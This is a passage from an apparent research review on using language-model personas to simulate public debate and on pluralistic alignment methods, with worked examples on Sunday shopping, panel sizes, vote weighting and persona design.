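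Satisfaction is a weak test of whether minority views affected the result, because a participant may like an articulate representative even if the final budget hardly reflects its arguments. The study also did not compare the budgets with those that groups of real people would have agreed on, and the "direct" discussions included only one human each. Anthis and colleagues say their simple task makes changes in group outcomes hard to identify, and recommend using such agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

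### Use in real policymaking

There is very little direct evidence that a simulated debate has changed a real policy, for better or worse. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to predict reactions to their decisions, but it does not name a decision that relied on such predictions. Most documented cases are trials, and many of them test something other than a policy debate.

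Singapore's government technology agency has built a tool called Echo, which uses personas based on real focus groups to simulate responses to draft announcements. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes a test on a $2 billion scheme to help employers pay for wage increases. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, and a critical intellectual persona asked what would change once the three years of support ended. The second question concerned the policy itself, not just its wording, but the article does not report that the scheme changed. The agency says the personas do not represent public opinion and officials should use them to prepare for focus groups with real people.

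The Japanese town of Samukawa is using virtual residents to help plan shared public buildings, according to *博報堂、生成AIで自治体の政策検討を支援* (2026), a press release from Hakuhodo, the company that supplies them. The project includes workshops with officials and real residents, and the release reports no resulting decision. In Britain, civil servants have signed up for software that lets them try out proposals on AI copies of ministers, The Spectator Australia (2025) reported, but this simulates politicians rather than the public. Jiang and Lin's *Simulating Social Perceptions with LLMs* describes a simulation of how Chinese people see the government's "common prosperity" programme, but reports no effect on the policy.

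Simulations may have influenced policy even though no cases are known, since officials may not disclose informal tests. It may also be too early for cases to have appeared. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, because policymaking depends on trust and politicians have a lot to lose if they appear to leave decisions to a model they cannot explain.

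Harm would also be hard to prove. If a council drops a plan because simulated residents dislike it, nobody finds out how real residents would have responded. Luo and colleagues warn that even a result everyone accepts as provisional can gain authority once it enters the official record, and that later models may then be calibrated against it. The council could, for example, judge its next simulation against the 95% support for the tram. The evidence so far supports the fourth premise well for simulated results, but its extension to real policy remains a prediction.

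## Pluralistic alignment as a remedy

Alignment tuning usually pushes a model towards one approved answer to each question. Pluralistic alignment instead aims for a model that can express the range of values people hold. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions of this range, which much later work has adopted.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

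In the definitions, x is a question, y is an answer and M is a model.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The window is the set of all reasonable answers:

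W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that its response sets out all the answers in the window together and includes none from outside it.

Steerable pluralism concerns a set A of attributes, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a particular value. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every question x and every attribute a in A, its response M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it.

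Distributional pluralism concerns a population G. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if it gives each answer as often as the people in G do:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer y.

Whoever applies one of these three definitions has to decide which answers are reasonable, which attributes a user may request, or which population the model should match. A general chatbot has no obvious population to match, but a simulated debate usually does, because it is about a particular town or country.

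Each form also has a typical failure. An Overton-pluralistic answer can create false balance by placing a weakly supported view beside a well-supported one, which is why Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steering by a broad attribute, such as nationality, can produce stereotypes. Distributional pluralism makes a model's answers vary at random, which is unhelpful when a user needs consistent behaviour.

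### Sunday shopping in all three forms

Suppose a town is divided over Sunday shopping as the raters were in the earlier example: 40% want shops closed, 25% want short hours and 35% want unlimited hours.

An Overton-pluralistic model asked what the town should do would describe all three positions and the reasons people give for them. A steerably pluralistic model told to answer as a baker who wants shops closed for religious reasons would argue for closure on those grounds, without accepting short hours as a compromise. A distributionally pluralistic model asked 1,000 times to answer as a resident would choose closure about 400 times, short hours about 250 times and unlimited hours about 350 times.

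A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. A list of three positions does not show which would win a vote. A model that plays the baker perfectly may still choose unlimited hours whenever it isn't assigned a role. Even perfect distributional pluralism does not guarantee that every view is represented in a debate. If six participants are drawn at random from this town, at least one of the three positions will be missing 29% of the time.

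Different stages of a simulated debate therefore need different forms.

| Stage | Form needed | Failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the opening positions | Distributional | Nearly all the residents start out in favour of short hours |
| Speaking and replying | Steerable | The baker argues only about staff costs, or gives in after one round |
| Summarizing the arguments | Overton | The summary omits the religious objection |
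| Counting the final positions | Distributional | The vote exaggerates the majority |

The final count is the hardest stage to check because it should match what residents would think after a debate, and an ordinary survey measures only what they think now. A wider objection is that matching today's opinions can freeze them. If a simulation has to end with the same shares as the latest poll, persuasion cannot change the overall result. Surveys also go out of date. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, notes that the shares of responses depend on when and how researchers collected them. It also distinguishes describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

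The objection is strong against a model that treats an old survey as a permanent record of a group's views. It is weaker if the model uses the survey only to set opening positions, records its date and replaces it when newer data are available. Positions can then change during the debate, although researchers still need real deliberations, such as the Korean reactor panel, to judge whether the changes are realistic.

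### How many viewpoints current models cover

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned the Overton definition into a score. They recruited 1,209 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions on politics, religion, work and family. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' responses represented their view, and voted on statements other participants had written.

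The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for one response is

Coverage = (number of viewpoints covered) / (number of viewpoints in the window).

One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, and the researchers identified six viewpoints from the votes. If a response represents only the 61% who want stricter laws and another 5% who want some regulation but affirm gun rights, its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers also calculated coverage weighted by each viewpoint's number of supporters, which is 0.66 in this case.

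Averaged over all the questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Their average weighted score was higher than their unweighted one (0.48 compared with 0.39), so they covered popular viewpoints better than rare ones. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.687, which means almost a third of the viewpoints had no model that represented them well.

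The models date from early 2025 or before. The score measures whether people feel represented, which is a stricter test than whether a response mentions their view. A response that mentions a view can still earn a low rating if it states the view weakly or gives most of its space to others. The stricter test is better for a summary of objections, because a weakly stated objection is easy to dismiss.

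Nobody seems to have tested Overton pluralism within a minority. Wu and Bodhwani could classify four works on Overton pluralism by aim and population, and all four used a population as a whole. A response could therefore include "the Muslim view" of a policy and score well while leaving out the disagreement among Muslims.

### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

A single reward model averages its raters' preferences, so one remedy is to train several. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) gives each group of raters its own reward model, then tunes the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

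The developer first chooses the number of groups. An algorithm then sorts the raters by their choices:

1. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
3. It repeats both steps until the groups settle.

During tuning, the method calculates each group's average reward, finds the lowest and adjusts the language model to raise it. Another group may then have the lowest reward, so the method checks again at every step. With R_u(π) for the average reward of group u under the tuned model π, the objective is to maximize

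min_u R_u(π) − β KL(π, π₀),

where the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀.

A small example shows how this changes the result. Suppose that 80% of raters want answer A and 20% want answer B, and that each group gains 1 point from its preferred answer and nothing from the other. If the model gives A with probability p, the majority receives p points on average and the minority receives 1 − p. The average over all raters is

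0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

which is highest when p = 1, so the minority's answer disappears. The smaller of p and 1 − p is highest when p = 0.5, so under the new objective the model gives each answer half the time.

This restores answer B but does not reproduce the public's mix of views, because a fifth of the raters now receive half of the answers. A compromise answer, C, can cause a worse problem. Suppose C is worth 0.6 points to both groups. Ignoring the penalty, the model scores highest by always giving C, since each group then gets 0.6 points instead of 0.5. The method protects the worst-off group by removing both groups' positions. The compromise may be excellent advice for a town council, but it would leave a simulated debate with no one arguing for either side.

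No policy can satisfy both people who want shops closed on Sundays and people who want them open all day. The researchers' first experiment could not reveal this problem because the preferences in it were compatible. They tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews for an 80% majority that wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones. Standard tuning produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

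A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the figure fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. The researchers then tuned Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its new answers with its old ones by each group's standards. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the new answers won only 45% to 46% of the comparisons by the minority's standards, across three pairs of groups. With the new method they won 56% to 60%, and the majority's results also improved slightly. This is encouraging, but the test had only 50 prompts, and simulated raters have much tidier preferences than people.

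The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but the raters' choices don't give enough information to do this fully. Adding 10 points to all of one group's rewards would leave its predicted choices unchanged but make the group look better off, so the method would neglect it. Developers therefore have to put the rewards on a common scale themselves. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less compute, adds that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable.

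Critics can also object that a developer has to choose the number of groups in advance, because the algorithm only assigns people to groups. If the developer chooses two, a small third group is merged into whichever one it resembles more and is outvoted there.

Groups can also be based on values instead of demographics. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), describes raters by "value profiles", written summaries of the values that could explain a person's earlier judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in those judgments. Groups based on the profiles predicted raters' judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. Using these groups answers part of the objection, but it requires earlier judgments from every rater, and someone still has to set the number of groups. Wu and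 Bodhwani also warn that a group that predicts choices well may not correspond to any real community.

### Keeping raters' disagreement, and the conflict with safety limits

Developers could also keep the training method and stop discarding disagreement from the data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases.

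The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, used each version to tune seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' output.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only one rater's rating | −0.146 |
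| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

Some of the advantage of keeping every rating might come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it also leaves one label per response. Averages probably help because one person's objection can change them. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1, but the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2.

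The experiment shows that keeping disagreement need not make a model less safe, but lower toxicity does not show that minority opinions returned. Other results from the same study suggest that lower toxicity and better representation can conflict. Tuning on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic models than tuning on men's. Models scored higher on "emotional awareness" when tuned on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and from White rather than Black participants. A developer who chose raters only to improve these scores would have a reason to leave out conservatives and Black people.

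Sorensen and colleagues' definitions leave room for safety limits. Developers may exclude unsafe answers from the Overton window and refuse some requests for steering, such as a request for hate speech. Distributional pluralism is harder to reconcile with such limits, because a model that matches a population will produce a harmful opinion as often as the population does. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first filtering the answers for reasonableness, but this standard raises its own difficulties.

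Filtering can also make the simulated public look more united than the real one. If a population splits 60/35/5 and a filter removes the smallest view, the remaining shares become 63% and 37%. A report on the simulation can avoid misleading readers by stating which view the filter removed and how many people hold it. The conflict should be rare in policy debates, since a limit based on harm would exclude few positions on shop hours, taxes or housing.

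### Adding community models

Many users cannot retrain a commercial model, so Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, paired a main model with smaller models that each represent a community. They trained each smaller model from a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a different collection of text. Their standard set had six community models, trained on news and social media from the American left, centre and right.

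When a question arrives, every community model first writes a comment on it. The main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

- For Overton pluralism, it combines all the comments into one response.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its response on that comment.
- For distributional pluralism, it estimates the probability of each answer once for every comment, and the system averages the estimates with weights for the size of each community.

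For example, if the main model gives a congestion charge a 70% chance of support when shown the left's comment and 30% when shown the right's, and the two communities are equally large, the estimate is 50%.

The method increased the share of relevant values that responses covered by an average of 68.5%. Asking a model to reflect diverse values was less reliable and often led to a rigid "on one hand, on the other" answer. The method generally worked better when the main model was alignment-tuned, because that model had to summarize and select. Few other remedies benefit from the skills that alignment tuning adds.

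In the steering test, models had to name the most common answer of various American groups. The method reached 50.8% accuracy with Llama 2 13B, the main model, and 56.4% with ChatGPT, compared with 45.6% and 53.1% for the best alternative on each. The gains are modest, and the test is flawed for the present purpose because a model that gives every member of a group the group's most common answer would get a perfect score.

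If a community is missing, a user can train another model and add it without changing the rest of the system. But someone has to notice the gap and find enough text by that community, which would be hard for groups that write little online. Each community also contributes only one comment, so disagreement within it can't reach the main model.

### Mixing perspectives within demographic groups

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this last problem without additional training. Its method uses three steps to estimate how a country's population would answer a survey question.

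1. It forms demographic groups. A language model chooses the traits that matter for the question, always including age and gender and sometimes adding education, religion or ethnicity. Public statistics supply the share of people with each trait. The language model then removes combinations that it considers implausible.
2. It writes several perspectives for each group, so that people with the same traits can disagree.
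3. It estimates the probability of each answer from every perspective, averages the estimates within each group, and then averages the groups.

The researchers tested the method on 28,763 question-country pairs covering 131 countries. They measured error with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On this test and a smaller one about health and the environment, the method's error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, depending on the test and the model. With Qwen3-14B on the larger test, the method's error was 0.276, compared with 0.337 for Modular Pluralism.

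The largest improvements came where models had shown what Wu and colleagues call "majority-default collapse", in which a model puts most of its probability on one answer although many people chose others. Contested questions are common, as no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the combinations. On one question where the most popular answer had only 30%, simple prompting and Modular Pluralism both concentrated on a single option, so their errors were 0.169 and 0.177, compared with 0.019 for the new method.

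Averaging many estimates tends to spread predictions across the possible answers, and spread-out predictions can score well on divided questions, as the base models in SimBench showed. This may explain part of the method's accuracy but not all of it, because the method also had the lowest error on questions where most people agreed.

With one of the models, allowing only one perspective per group raised the error for whole countries from 0.211 to 0.314 and the error for specific subgroups from 0.267 to 0.381. The improvement for subgroups when several perspectives were used shows that the national gain did not come only from errors cancelling out. It also supports the earlier evidence that treating a group as a single voice is a large part of the problem.

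Giving every group equal weight worked better overall than weighting groups by size, apparently because the estimates for larger groups were less accurate. But it is unclear how equal weights represent the public, and Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting a perspective in two can raise its influence without any change in opinion. If the elderly are one of four equally weighted groups, they have 25% of the influence. Dividing them into two groups makes five groups in total and raises their share to 40%.

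Even the weights for group size are approximate, because the method multiplies the shares of separate traits. If 20% of a country's population are women over 60 and 10% of the population have a degree, the method gives 2% as the share of women over 60 with a degree, although older women may have had fewer chances to study. Wu and colleagues also warn that removing implausible combinations can delete real minorities. If a model classes devout young academics as implausible, they will be left out of the simulation.

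Demographic Pluralism outputs a set of percentages, so it can help with the opening positions of a debate but does not supply the speeches. It improves how well models estimate percentages, which the tuned models described earlier already did better than speaking as individuals.

### Training for spread

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on questions that have many valid answers, instead of using the usual instruction tuning. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, ratings by individual people, poems and random draws from numerical distributions.

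Each training example describes a task and then gives a series of answers from the same source, such as one person's replies to a survey, in random order. The model receives the description and the survey questions as input but is trained only to predict the answers, in a single pass through the data.

Before a person's first answer in the series, the model has only the description, so it predicts best by giving each possible answer a probability that matches how often people who fit the description would give it. After a few answers, it can predict better by adjusting to that particular person. For example, someone who has opposed three taxes is more likely, but not certain, to oppose a fourth. The training therefore encourages both distributional and steerable pluralism, and it uses the mass-covering objective of next-word training rather than the mode-seeking objective of preference training.

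The researchers applied spectrum tuning to three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets they had not used in training. Across these 21 comparisons, the spectrum-tuned models matched the target distributions better than the base models in 10 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The ordinary instruction-tuned models did worse than the base models in 20. On an international opinion survey, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance above) for Gemma 3 12B was 0.270 after ordinary instruction tuning, 0.094 for the base model and 0.077 after spectrum tuning. The spectrum-tuned models also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models, which makes them much easier to use.

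Spectrum tuning improved predictions about individuals only slightly. When Gemma predicted a person's next answer in the World Values Survey from their earlier ones, it was right 42.6% of the time after spectrum tuning, 42.1% as a base model and 40.4% after instruction tuning. Calibration differed more, with Gemma's probabilities off by an average of less than one percentage point after spectrum tuning and 22 points after instruction tuning. A well-calibrated model can reproduce disagreement among people with the same background, whereas an overconfident one would give nearly all of them the same answer.

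This approach also reduces the danger of freezing opinions, because users can put recent survey answers in the prompt without retraining the model. However, spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored precise instructions such as a required length. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues think that producing the best single chat answer may fundamentally conflict with producing a faithful spread of answers, in which case users would need a separate model for each.

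In a simulated debate, a spectrum-tuned model could choose the participants' positions and an ordinary tuned model could write their speeches. The speeches could then drift towards the ordinary model's own lean, a kind of drift that Jang and colleagues observed. Nobody has yet tested whether spectrum tuning prevents that drift.

Safety limits also affect this remedy, because outsiders need the base model to apply it and companies often withhold base models. The researchers leave open whether companies can offer highly steerable models while keeping their safety constraints.

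### Values that go together

A model could satisfy the distributional definition on every question and still misrepresent what people believe, because the definition treats each question separately. Suppose half of a town wants shops closed on Sundays and gambling advertisements banned, both for religious reasons, and the other half wants neither. A model that decides each answer independently gets both totals right. But because its answers don't reflect the religious values that connect the two views, only a quarter of its simulated residents want both measures, and half want exactly one, a position nobody in the town holds.

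*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a January 2026 study, tested whether models preserve such connections. It compared two ways of making one small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer as ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was an ordinary persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, for which other researchers had trained a separate version of the model on Reddit posts by members of each group. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

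On single questions, the trained versions came closer to the human answers than the personas did for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then calculated how strongly each pair of questions was related across the groups, for example whether groups that valued religion more also valued obedience more. They compared the pattern of these relationships in the simulated and human data, scoring a perfect match as 1.

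| | Trained versions | Personas | Two halves of the human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between questions | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.999 |
| Between broad topics | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.997 |

Training improved the answers to single questions but not the connections between questions, where the personas did slightly better. Both methods did worse on the relationships between broad topics, such as religion and politics, which are closest to what people mean by a system of values. The personas usually showed too little disagreement, while the trained versions often showed too much.

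The result comes from one small model and the averages of ten broad groups, so it does not show how well larger models connect a single person's beliefs. Spectrum tuning might do better because it trains on series of answers from the same person, but its tests scored one answer at a time.

One could strengthen the distributional definition by applying it to a whole questionnaire, so that the model has to produce each complete set of answers as often as people do. Surveys are too small to check this directly, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, most of which few or no respondents would choose. Comparing answers to pairs of questions is more practical, since ten questions form only 45 pairs, and it would catch the error about Sunday closing and gambling advertisements.

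## Diverse personas and mixed models as a remedy

Most people who build a simulated debate cannot retrain the model behind it, but they can choose who takes part, what each persona's description contains, which model plays which part and how the votes count. These choices cost much less than retraining. A small panel can also leave people out by chance, a problem that these choices address and better training would not.

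### How many seats a minority view needs

If a share p of the population holds a view and the designer draws n personas at random, the chance that nobody on the panel holds it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When 5% of people hold the view, this chance is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, for a panel of six, and 0.54 for a panel of twelve. For a 95% chance of at least one holder, the panel needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

seats, which is 59 when p is 5%. For small minorities the answer is close to 3/p.

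| Share who hold the view | Chance of absence, 6 seats | Chance of absence, 12 seats | Seats for a 95% chance of one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 59 |
| 2% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 149 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 299 |

The table's figures apply only if every persona expresses its assigned view. In experiments by Lyman and colleagues, tuned models matched an attitude stated in the prompt only about 60% of the time. At that rate, a view held by 5% would come up as rarely as one held by 3%, so the panel would need 99 seats instead of 59.

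Panels of that size are unwieldy because every agent has to read what all the others say. Ten rooms of six give about the same chance that the view comes up in at least one room, but 77% of the agents who hold it would have no one else in their room who shares it.

### Stratifying, oversampling and reweighting

Stratified sampling leaves less to chance. The designer divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of personas from each. If 5% of a town's residents are farmers, a stratified panel of twenty always includes one farmer, whereas a random panel would include none 36% of the time.

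Including a farmer persona does not guarantee that the agent will raise farmers' objections, because farmers disagree with one another and the model may not know what they think. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) notes that human deliberation usually gets its diversity from stratified random selection. Using several agents does not ensure diversity, because models trained on overlapping text start from similar views. The designer therefore has to measure the panel's diversity separately. Stratifying the panel by opinion would be safer than stratifying it by occupation, but it requires a survey that asked about those opinions.

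Proportional strata also fail on small panels. On a panel of twelve, a group that makes up 5% of the population would get 0.6 of a seat. The usual solution is to oversample the group, giving it more seats than its share, and correct for this by weighting the votes. Each persona's vote is weighted by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the panel.

Suppose a panel of twelve debates a pesticide ban, with three seats for farmers, who make up 5% of the electorate, and nine for other residents. All three farmers oppose the ban, and six of the nine others support it, so the raw vote is a 6–6 tie. When votes are weighted to match the electorate, each farmer counts as 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 of a vote and each other resident as 0.95/0.75 ≈ 1.27. Support then comes to 7.6 votes out of 12, or 63%. The weighting allows three farmers to take part in the debate without overstating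 their share of the electorate in the result.

The weights belong only in the vote count, because applying them to the list of objections would defeat the purpose of the extra seats. Weighting also cannot undo any influence the farmers had during the debate. If the three farmers persuade two supporters to change sides, weighted support falls to 42%, although the lone farmer on a proportional panel might have persuaded nobody. A designer who wants both a realistic vote and a full list of objections can run two panels, one proportional and one oversampled.

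As with silicon sampling, reweighting cannot correct the personas' answers. When Jang and colleagues reweighted their Korean personas to match the make-up of the national surveys, the results barely changed. Each demographic group's answers differed from the real group's by 21 to 40 points on average, so no mixture of the groups could have come close on most questions.

Another approach is to weight agents by their answers instead of their demographics. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generated up to 300 agents with varied ideologies, dispositions and values. They then used regression to find a small weighted set whose combined answers matched a real survey, and tested that set on questions they had held back. Across 14 Pew surveys, the mean squared error was 0.014, or roughly 12 percentage points per answer. Census-based profiles weighted the same way had an error of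 0.029, or about 17 points. On one survey, taking a simple average of all the agents instead of using the fitted weights roughly doubled the typical error, from 9 to 18 points.

On average, agents generated for the United States matched Hong Kong's answers slightly better than agents generated for Hong Kong did. But the Hong Kong agents more often did better on the questions where the two places differ most and distinctive local values matter. The method also needs real answers to most of a survey's questions. And an agent with a weight of 8% does not represent any identifiable 8% of the public, so a council could not tell whose objection it was hearing.

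### What to put in a persona

Demographic facts about a person are easy to obtain, but giving them to a model often does little to make its answers match that person's. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models up to eight facts about each of roughly 2,300 Americans, including age, education, religion and ethnicity. The models then answered 31 World Values Survey questions as that person. Llama-2-13B matched the real answer 37.0% of the time without the facts and 36.6% with them. Qwen3-4B's match rate rose from 39.1% to 39.8% with the facts. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

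These averages hide larger changes in small groups. With the added facts, Llama's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job. Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that detailed personas can shift error onto such groups. But both models became two to three points more accurate for the 45 people with the least education. Results for so few people are unreliable, and each model answered each question only once. These results are a good reason to check small groups separately, but they do not show that personas generally harm them.

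Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) are more positive about personas in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They tested six models on American and German surveys, building each persona from five of a respondent's recorded characteristics or answers. The models matched the population's spread of opinion better with personas than without them, and personas worked best on questions where people's answers varied most. The two studies are compatible because Taday Morocho and colleagues scored individual answers, which a model can often get right while missing all disagreement.

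Personas also worked better when Fröhling and colleagues used statistics to find the answers most closely related to the target question than when a model chose the facts. The statistical method requires real answers to the target question, so for a new policy a designer would have to use answers to a similar older question. More facts are not always better, since in an earlier experiment that Fröhling and colleagues describe, three well-chosen past opinions predicted a person's answers as well as demographics, ideology and sixteen random opinions combined.

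Life stories can help when they come from real people. Fröhling and colleagues report that personas based on interviews gave the best predictions in another study, that those based on structured survey records did about as well, and that those based on four basic facts did much worse. Survey records are cheaper than interviews and keep real combinations of traits together, such as a devout young academic's religion and occupation. But the records must be relevant to the subject. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from people's behaviour in unrelated areas rarely beat a prompt that gave a single demographic trait. This was partly because people's demographics were guessed wrongly, and the personas improved substantially when the true demographics were available.

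The remaining option is to state a persona's values outright, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from age or income. Atif and colleagues found that two of three models expressed assigned values more often without demographic details. However, the designer then has to know which values people hold and in what proportions. A persona described only as "focused on security" also has no business, family or street, so it may miss the practical objections that a council most needs to hear.

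### Personas that a model writes

Census tables do not record what people believe or enjoy, so designers often ask a language model to invent these details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested the effect with about a million personas and six open models. They compared four kinds of persona, each with more invented content than the last:

1. Census facts alone, namely age, sex, race and state, in their real combinations.
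2. The same facts plus income, occupation and similar details, which the model chose from fixed categories.
3. Further details in the model's own words, such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
4. A free-form description of the person.

The personas then voted in simulations of the last three American presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, those based only on census facts came closest to the real 2024 result. As the amount of invented content grew, the simulated vote moved toward the Democrats, who won every state when the personas had free-form descriptions. The 2016 and 2020 simulations showed a similar drift, even though the models' training data probably included the results. Having a different model play the personas did not remove the problem, although one further model, Yi-34B Chat, leaned strongly to the right.

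One possible cause is that the descriptions were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and seldom mentioned hardship. The more the model had invented, the more positive a simple sentiment program rated them. A model that gives nearly everyone a contented life leaves out people who object to a policy because their lives are difficult, such as a tenant who is behind on the rent.

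Li, Chen and colleagues also asked about everyday preferences. Personas with more invented detail more often chose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, the liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare these with, so they show that the details changed the sample, but only the election results show that the details made it worse. A designer can avoid the worst of the problem by never letting the model invent a trait that largely determines the answer, as political affiliation does for a persona's vote.

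### Plurals and later attempts to protect disagreement

*Plurals*, a toolkit by Ashkinaze and colleagues, was an early system to combine several of these techniques. It can draw personas from the American National Election Studies, using the survey's weights so that the sample resembles the country. Agents can answer separately, build on one another's answers in a chain, debate in pairs, or form a network in which one agent's comments reach many others. In one example, a woman's comments on an email about a workplace incident go to a human resources manager, a public relations representative and a new employee, which gives her more influence than a single vote would.

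Personas with full survey profiles gave more varied answers than personas with only an ideology in every comparison using Claude Sonnet and 95% of those using GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that this is almost true by definition, since the prompts were more varied. They also had real conservatives and liberals choose between proposals shaped by a simulated focus group of their own side and proposals a model wrote without one. Conservatives preferred the focus group's ideas for selling solar panels in 88% of trials. Liberals preferred its ideas for charter schools in 69% and for homeless shelters in 66%. These results are promising for persuading a broad audience, but they do not show whether the focus groups included conservatives or liberals who disagree with most of their own side.

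Later work tested whether prompts can keep a panel diverse. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents with evenly balanced opinions into ten-round discussions of contested topics. All the agents in a discussion ran on the same small model. For comparison, the same agents also gave monologues for ten rounds, as in the Korean study.

On average, the isolated agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions. The groups ended with less variance than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 groups all the agents that still took a side took the same side. This group effect is much stronger than the one in the Korean debates. The smaller models, larger groups and longer discussions may explain the difference.

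Fadel and colleagues then tried three protections:

- Each agent kept a private opinion apart from its public reply, with encouragement to trust its own view when others seemed to be following the crowd.
- Agents received the arguments without names and in two different orders, and changed their opinion only if both orders moved them the same way.
- Each agent had to begin from an observation about its own everyday role.

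Each protection preserved more variance than an ordinary discussion in 65 to 84 of 108 runs, but none prevented the loss. Mostly, variance still halved, about one round later, so a designer who uses these protections should also keep the debate short. Restating each agent's starting position had a larger effect in the Korean debates, but it almost stopped the agents from changing position.

Keeping agents' positions diverse does not preserve the reasons behind them. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents instructed to be stubborn kept much more varied stances than other agents, but they dropped facts from the discussion at about the same rate. A minority position could therefore last until the final vote even after the evidence for it had disappeared from the discussion.

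### A different model for each perspective

Sela built the AI Council, a system that can run each perspective on a different model so that the participants do not all share one model's leanings.

In each deliberation, three "champions" each argue for a different policy option, criticize the other two and reply to criticism. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options. Each evaluator is told to judge by one value, such as security, simplicity or performance, and none sees the others' rankings.

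Sela used two policy questions. The first was how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe, and the options were intensive family support, placement outside the home and standard services. The second was whether cities should respond to high housing costs with rent control, looser zoning rules or public housing. For each question, Sela ran 25 deliberations in which all the agents used Mistral-7B and 35 in which each evaluator used a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 120 across both questions.

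The main measure was first-choice concentration. If the most popular option is the first choice of m of the seven evaluators, the published values follow

(m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3),

which is 100% when all seven agree. The lowest possible value is 14.3%, when the most popular option has three votes.

| | One model | Seven models | Seven models, weighted by coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
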